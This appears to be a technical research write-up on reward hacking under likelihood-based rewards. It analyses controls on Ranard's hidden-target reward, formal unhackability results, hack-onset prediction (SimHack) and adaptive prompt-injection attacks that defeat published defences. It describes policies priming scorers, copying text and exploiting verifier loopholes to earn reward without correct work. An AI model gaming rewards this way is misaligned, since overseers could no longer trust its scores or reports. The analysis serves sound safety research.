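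A training run also tests the whole training procedure, including parts outside the scoring formula. Someone auditing Yoon and colleagues' reward without training on it could have found that the likelihood bonus was worth a few hundredths of a point and dismissed it. The bonus had a large effect only when the algorithm compared responses that were otherwise equal. Similarly, someone auditing a hidden-target reward can find that priming adds just 0.02 nats to a forecast, but a training run would show whether that is enough to change the policy's messages.

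A policy may first learn to make better forecasts and discover a shortcut only once those improvements slow down. Zhao, Kang and colleagues' run with a frozen scorer looked healthy until about the 100th update, so stopping at the 50th would have given a reassuring result. A run with no sign of hacking is therefore evidence only about the length of training it covered. The longer JEPO experiments suggest that more computing power can also help, by giving useful reasoning time to develop.

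Results also vary between policies. The recipe that worked for Qwen2.5-3B failed at first for the 7B model from the same family. The re-implemented RLPR reward did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning on a 3B model and clearly better on an 8B one. A run in which GPT-5.5 did not hack Ranard's reward would therefore provide little evidence about GPT-5.4 nano, the riskier case.

Whether a hack emerges also depends on chance, because a policy must happen to produce a shortcut before training can reinforce it. If a hack emerged in 30 percent of runs, two runs with different random seeds would both be free of it 49 percent of the time. Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged their short-answer results over two seeds. Yoon and colleagues evaluated each trained model three times, which measures variation between evaluations but not between training runs.

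A training run on Ranard's reward would be most informative if it included his controls throughout. At regular intervals, the experimenter could use both the training scorer and Kimi K2.6 to score the policy's messages for unseen papers, then repeat the scoring with the messages swapped between equations. If scores for matched and mismatched messages rose together, the policy would be learning to prime the scorer. Comparing the messages with the most useful passages in the source text would help separate forecasting from copying.

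The existing benchmark is too small for such a run. It has about 900 equations for training, so 100 updates of 32 equations each would use every equation three or four times, making memorisation more likely. Ranard's script selects equations automatically, so it should be fairly easy to collect several thousand more from other papers. The original 1,363 could then serve as the test set.

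## What a finite set of passed controls allows one to conclude

Each control compares a predictor's messages with an alternative the experimenter thought of, but training can produce alternatives nobody considered. A finite list of comparisons therefore can't prove that a likelihood-based reward is safe to optimise, though it can support narrower claims.

### When a reward is unhackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards. The proxy is the reward that training maximises, and the true reward stands for what the designer wants. If J is the average reward a policy earns, the two rewards are hackable when some policies π and π′ satisfy

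J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their main theorem covers the set of all policies that can choose at random between outputs. On this set, an unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result still holds if the set includes only policies that already score well.

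An invented example with three messages shows why the condition is so strict.

| Message | True value | Likelihood reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good forecast | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vague forecast | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Both columns rank the messages in the same order, but they can rank policies differently. A policy that always writes the vague forecast gets a reward of 0.9 and has a true value of 0.4, while one that writes the good forecast half the time and nothing otherwise gets 0.5 on both. Training would favour the vague policy, although the other is better. To prevent such reversals, a likelihood reward would have to match the true value of every message, apart from a choice of scale and zero point. Ranard's score can't meet this condition for a designer who cares only about reasoning, because it also rewards correct guesses about notation.

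For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove only that, whatever the true reward is, there is an unhackable proxy that varies between policies but does not rank them exactly as the true reward does. This does not imply that any particular proxy, such as the clipped score, is unhackable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition. For a single message, it requires that the policies not all lie on one line. Policies that mix honest forecasts with one shortcut in different proportions do lie on a line. Their average reward rises or falls steadily with the shortcut's share, so a proxy that varies along the line ranks them either correctly or exactly backwards, depending on whether the shortcut earns more reward than the forecast.

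Apart from the fine-tuned control, which changes the scorer's weights, Ranard's ladder compares five conditions: an empty slot, nearby source text, more nearby source text, GPT-5.5's forecast and the true target. If we treat these as five policies and assume that copied text has no value, the clipped score never ranks a worse policy above a better one. The reward is then unhackable on those five policies, but this doesn't show that it would remain unhackable if a sixth were added.

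Skalse and colleagues say their definition of unhackability is arguably too strict, because two rewards can count as hackable on the basis of policies that training would never reach, or of a tiny difference in true value. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee against hacking, but does not show how likely hacking is in practice.

### Which routes the tests cover

The table shows how far Ranard's tests cover each attack route for GPT-5.5's forecasts. "Tested" means he ran a test that should expose the shortcut if the assumption in the last column holds. "Partly" means the test covers only some forms of the shortcut. "Untested" means the test could expose the shortcut, but he doesn't report running it. A dash means the test isn't suited to that route.

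| Test | Copied source text | General priming | Scorer-specific strings | Forecast plus priming | Exploiting the floor | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty scaffold | – | Partly | – | – | – | An empty slot does not itself lower the score |
| Same-budget and triple-budget context | Tested | – | – | – | – | Other passages help little more than the text just before the equation |
| Fine-tuned control | Tested | Tested | – | – | Partly | The control scores at least as high as the best shortcut message |
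| Second scorer | – | – | Partly | Partly | – | The two scorers do not share the weakness |
| Scores without the floor | – | – | – | – | Tested | Overconfidence lowers the plain log-probability |
| Mismatched message | – | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | A wrong forecast does not mislead the scorer |
| Direct search | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | The search can find a shortcut if one exists |
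| Training pilot | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Longer runs and other policies behave similarly |

The largest gap in the controls is priming added to a real forecast. Only the comparison with a second scorer can detect this, and it would miss any added priming that works on both models. The table has no column for joint drift of policy and scorer because freezing the scorer rules it out.

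Passing several controls is weaker evidence if the controls share an assumption. If the fine-tuned control used only text close to the equation, as the context controls do, a policy could copy from several pages earlier and none of the controls would detect it.

GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts scored worse than the fine-tuned control and, once Ranard removed the floor, worse than nearby source text. For nano, the shortcuts marked "Tested" in those two rows of the table therefore remain possible.

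### What averages and zero counts leave open

One condition can score higher than another on average but lower on many individual items. For example, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on average with high reasoning than with medium reasoning, but with Qwen3-8B as the scorer, high reasoning did better on only 39 percent of the equations.

GPT-5.5's average advantage over the fine-tuned control was 0.082, with a standard error of 0.013 over 220 equations, but the control could still have won on many of them. If the equations were independent, the standard deviation for single equations would be about 0.19, and if the advantages were also normally distributed, the control would win on about a third of the equations. A policy that recognised those equations and matched the control on them would gain another 0.04 nats on average, about four times what GPT-5.5 gained from using high instead of low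 reasoning. This is only a rough illustration, because the real distribution is unlikely to be normal and there may be no message that matches the control.

Counting failures has a different limit. Suppose a shortcut occurs in a share p of cases. The chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the largest share that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95 percent confidence:

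p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Ranard's appendix shows five randomly chosen equations, and GPT-5.5's forecast beats nearby source text on all five. By the exact formula, source text could still beat the forecast on up to 45 percent of equations. If someone inspected all 1,363 of GPT-5.5's messages and found no hack, the upper limit on the share of messages with hacks would be about 0.22 percent. But the messages come from 138 papers, and messages about the same paper are not independent. With one message per paper, the limit would be about 2.2 percent.

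These limits apply only to messages from the policy that the experimenter sampled, and training changes the policy. Many methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, equal to a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The policy that maximises the average reward r minus this penalty is

π(Z ∣ X) ∝ π₀(Z ∣ X) · exp(r(Z) / β)

If a shortcut earns Δ more reward than a forecast, its odds relative to the forecast grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β). With an advantage of 0.02 nats and a β of 0.002, that factor is about 22,000. A shortcut that first appeared in one message out of 1,000 would end up in 96 percent of them. A real run may stop well short of this, but a clean sample from the starting policy is clearly weak evidence of where training leads.

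### Predicting hacking from the starting policy

Two recent papers try to predict how reward hacking develops. Both study rewards from automatic tests, which either accept or reject a response.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, assume a test that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. In their simplest example, there is one prompt with three possible responses: a correct one with probability p_G, a hack with probability p_H and a rejected one. Under idealised training, the log-odds of the hack relative to the correct response change at the rate

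(1 − p_G − p_H)(p_H − p_G)

So whichever accepted response is more common gains on the other, even though both earn the same reward.

They also ran simulations with several starting mixtures in a simple task where the policy makes one choice per prompt. When hacks made up 10 percent of accepted responses at the start, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30 percent, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50 percent it declined throughout. In general, though, the starting share alone does not determine how correctness changes, because an update that makes correct responses more likely can also make hacks more or less likely, and this side effect can outweigh the influence of the share.

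A likelihood reward adds another factor, because a shortcut and a forecast rarely earn exactly the same. Suppose the rewards in the one-prompt example are 1 for a forecast, 1.2 for a shortcut and 0 for a useless message, with starting shares of 60, 10 and 30 percent. The average reward is 0.72, and the shortcut's log-odds relative to the forecast change at the rate

0.10 × (1.2 − 0.72) − 0.60 × (1 − 0.72) = −0.12

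At first the forecast gains on the shortcut because the forecast is more common. Once the useless messages have almost disappeared, the average reward rises above 1, so the forecast earns less than average and the shortcut begins to take over. This extension, which is not in Moya and colleagues' paper, shows that a low starting share for the shortcut can delay hacking without preventing it.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect hacks from the training record alone, because the prompts, responses, rewards and updates would be the same whether the accepted responses were right or wrong. In their language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the test checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. After training, the test accepted 99.4 percent of responses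 to new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. When the researchers used true labels for about a quarter of the accepted responses to correct the training, 95.2 percent were correct.

The argument partly applies to likelihood rewards. A rising score can come from either forecasting or priming, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart. When the target is hidden, an auditor can compare each message with the text the author wrote. This would expose messages that contain no forecast, but it would not show how much of a good forecast's score came from added priming.

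### SimHack

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict the onset of hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. They trained Qwen3 models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In the main version, the model could write its own test function, and its code earned full reward if it passed that function.

Deng and colleagues' simulator gives each programming problem a probability of a correct response, a hack or some other failure. At each step it draws responses from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using learned estimates of how an outcome on one problem affects the others. It does not model the network's weights. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes, which varied the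 order of the problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate. To check the predictions, they ran each recipe ten times. For comparison, they used five of those real runs to predict the other five.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the estimate of an early onset (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

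The average errors make both methods look slightly more accurate than they are, because both have an error of exactly zero for one recipe. This is probably because hacking never took over in that recipe, and Deng and colleagues assign such runs the final step as their onset. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent. The early-onset estimate, the step before which only a fifth of runs reach onset, matters most to a developer who wants to stop in time. On that estimate, the simulator was barely better than the five real runs.

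Deng and colleagues also found that a policy with a higher starting rate of hacking could reach the onset later than one with a lower rate. Sampling more responses per problem could make the onset earlier. Problem orders chosen with the simulator's help delayed it by 97 percent on average compared with four standard orders. An audit of only the reward formula would miss these effects.

SimHack would be hard to apply to Ranard's reward today. It needs a detector that labels each response, and learns from runs in which hacking occurred. Responses would be hard to label because a likelihood reward varies by degree and a single message can contain both a forecast and a shortcut. Swapping messages between equations could flag priming but not copied text. There are also no published training runs on Ranard's reward to learn from.

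Short pilots could supply such runs, and they need not take much compute. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) tested 50 candidate rewards by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps on each. The search took about 40 hours on one graphics card. The rewards were short programs, so a pilot with a separate scoring model would take more compute.

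Rewards that perform well individually can perform badly in combination. In one experiment, the average candidate reward reached an F1 score (a measure of answer quality from 0 to 1) of about 0.6, but a random combination of five reached only 0.047. A developer who adds a length penalty or a format bonus to a likelihood reward should therefore test the combination.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

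Many defences that protect language models against malicious prompts have done well on fixed tests but failed under later testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, using methods that included gradient search and reinforcement learning. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

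The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average. Attacks reworded in response to observed results succeeded 41.8 percent of the time. With a Llama model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points.

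Like these adaptive attackers, a policy in training gets feedback on every attempt and does more of what worked. But it may never try the right string, and a hidden target makes it harder for one string to work everywhere, so the success rates above are not estimates for likelihood rewards. They are still a good reason not to treat a result on fixed messages as evidence about optimised ones.

### Claims the evidence can support

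Controls can still inform decisions that don't require a guarantee. They show that nano is a riskier policy to train on this reward than GPT-5.5, so a developer with a limited monitoring budget can focus it on nano. They also make specific explanations unlikely, such as the idea that GPT-5.5's whole gain comes from repeating nearby text.

Ranard's controls are also easy to renew. His script can build a fresh benchmark from new papers, which protects against memorised targets, and he suggests adding new scorers and adversarially optimised controls. Any shortcut that appears in one training run could become a control for the next. New papers alone would not widen the coverage, because the existing controls would still miss the same shortcuts.

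Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment. The wording of the claim therefore matters, since a developer may rely on it when deciding whether to continue. The table lists suggested wordings from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Available for Ranard's reward? |
|---|---|---|
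| "On these papers, the forecasts raised the score more than the same amount of nearby source text did." | Context control, with errors that allow for similar equations within a paper | Yes, for all nine predictor settings and both scorers |
| "Nearby text and general priming are unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.5's average gain." | Fine-tuned control on unseen papers, and messages swapped between equations | Partly: the swap is missing |
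| "A search of this size found no string that adds more than 0.01 nats on unseen papers." | Direct search that also finds a shortcut planted as a check | No |
| "This policy showed no detectable hacking in this many training steps." | Several runs, with controls throughout, a scorer kept out of training and inspection of messages | No |
| "With this training procedure, fewer than one run in ten leads to detectable hacking." | About 30 independent runs without a single case, for 95 percent confidence | No |
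| "No policy can hack this reward." | Proof that the reward and the designer's true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders | No, and no finite set of tests could provide it |
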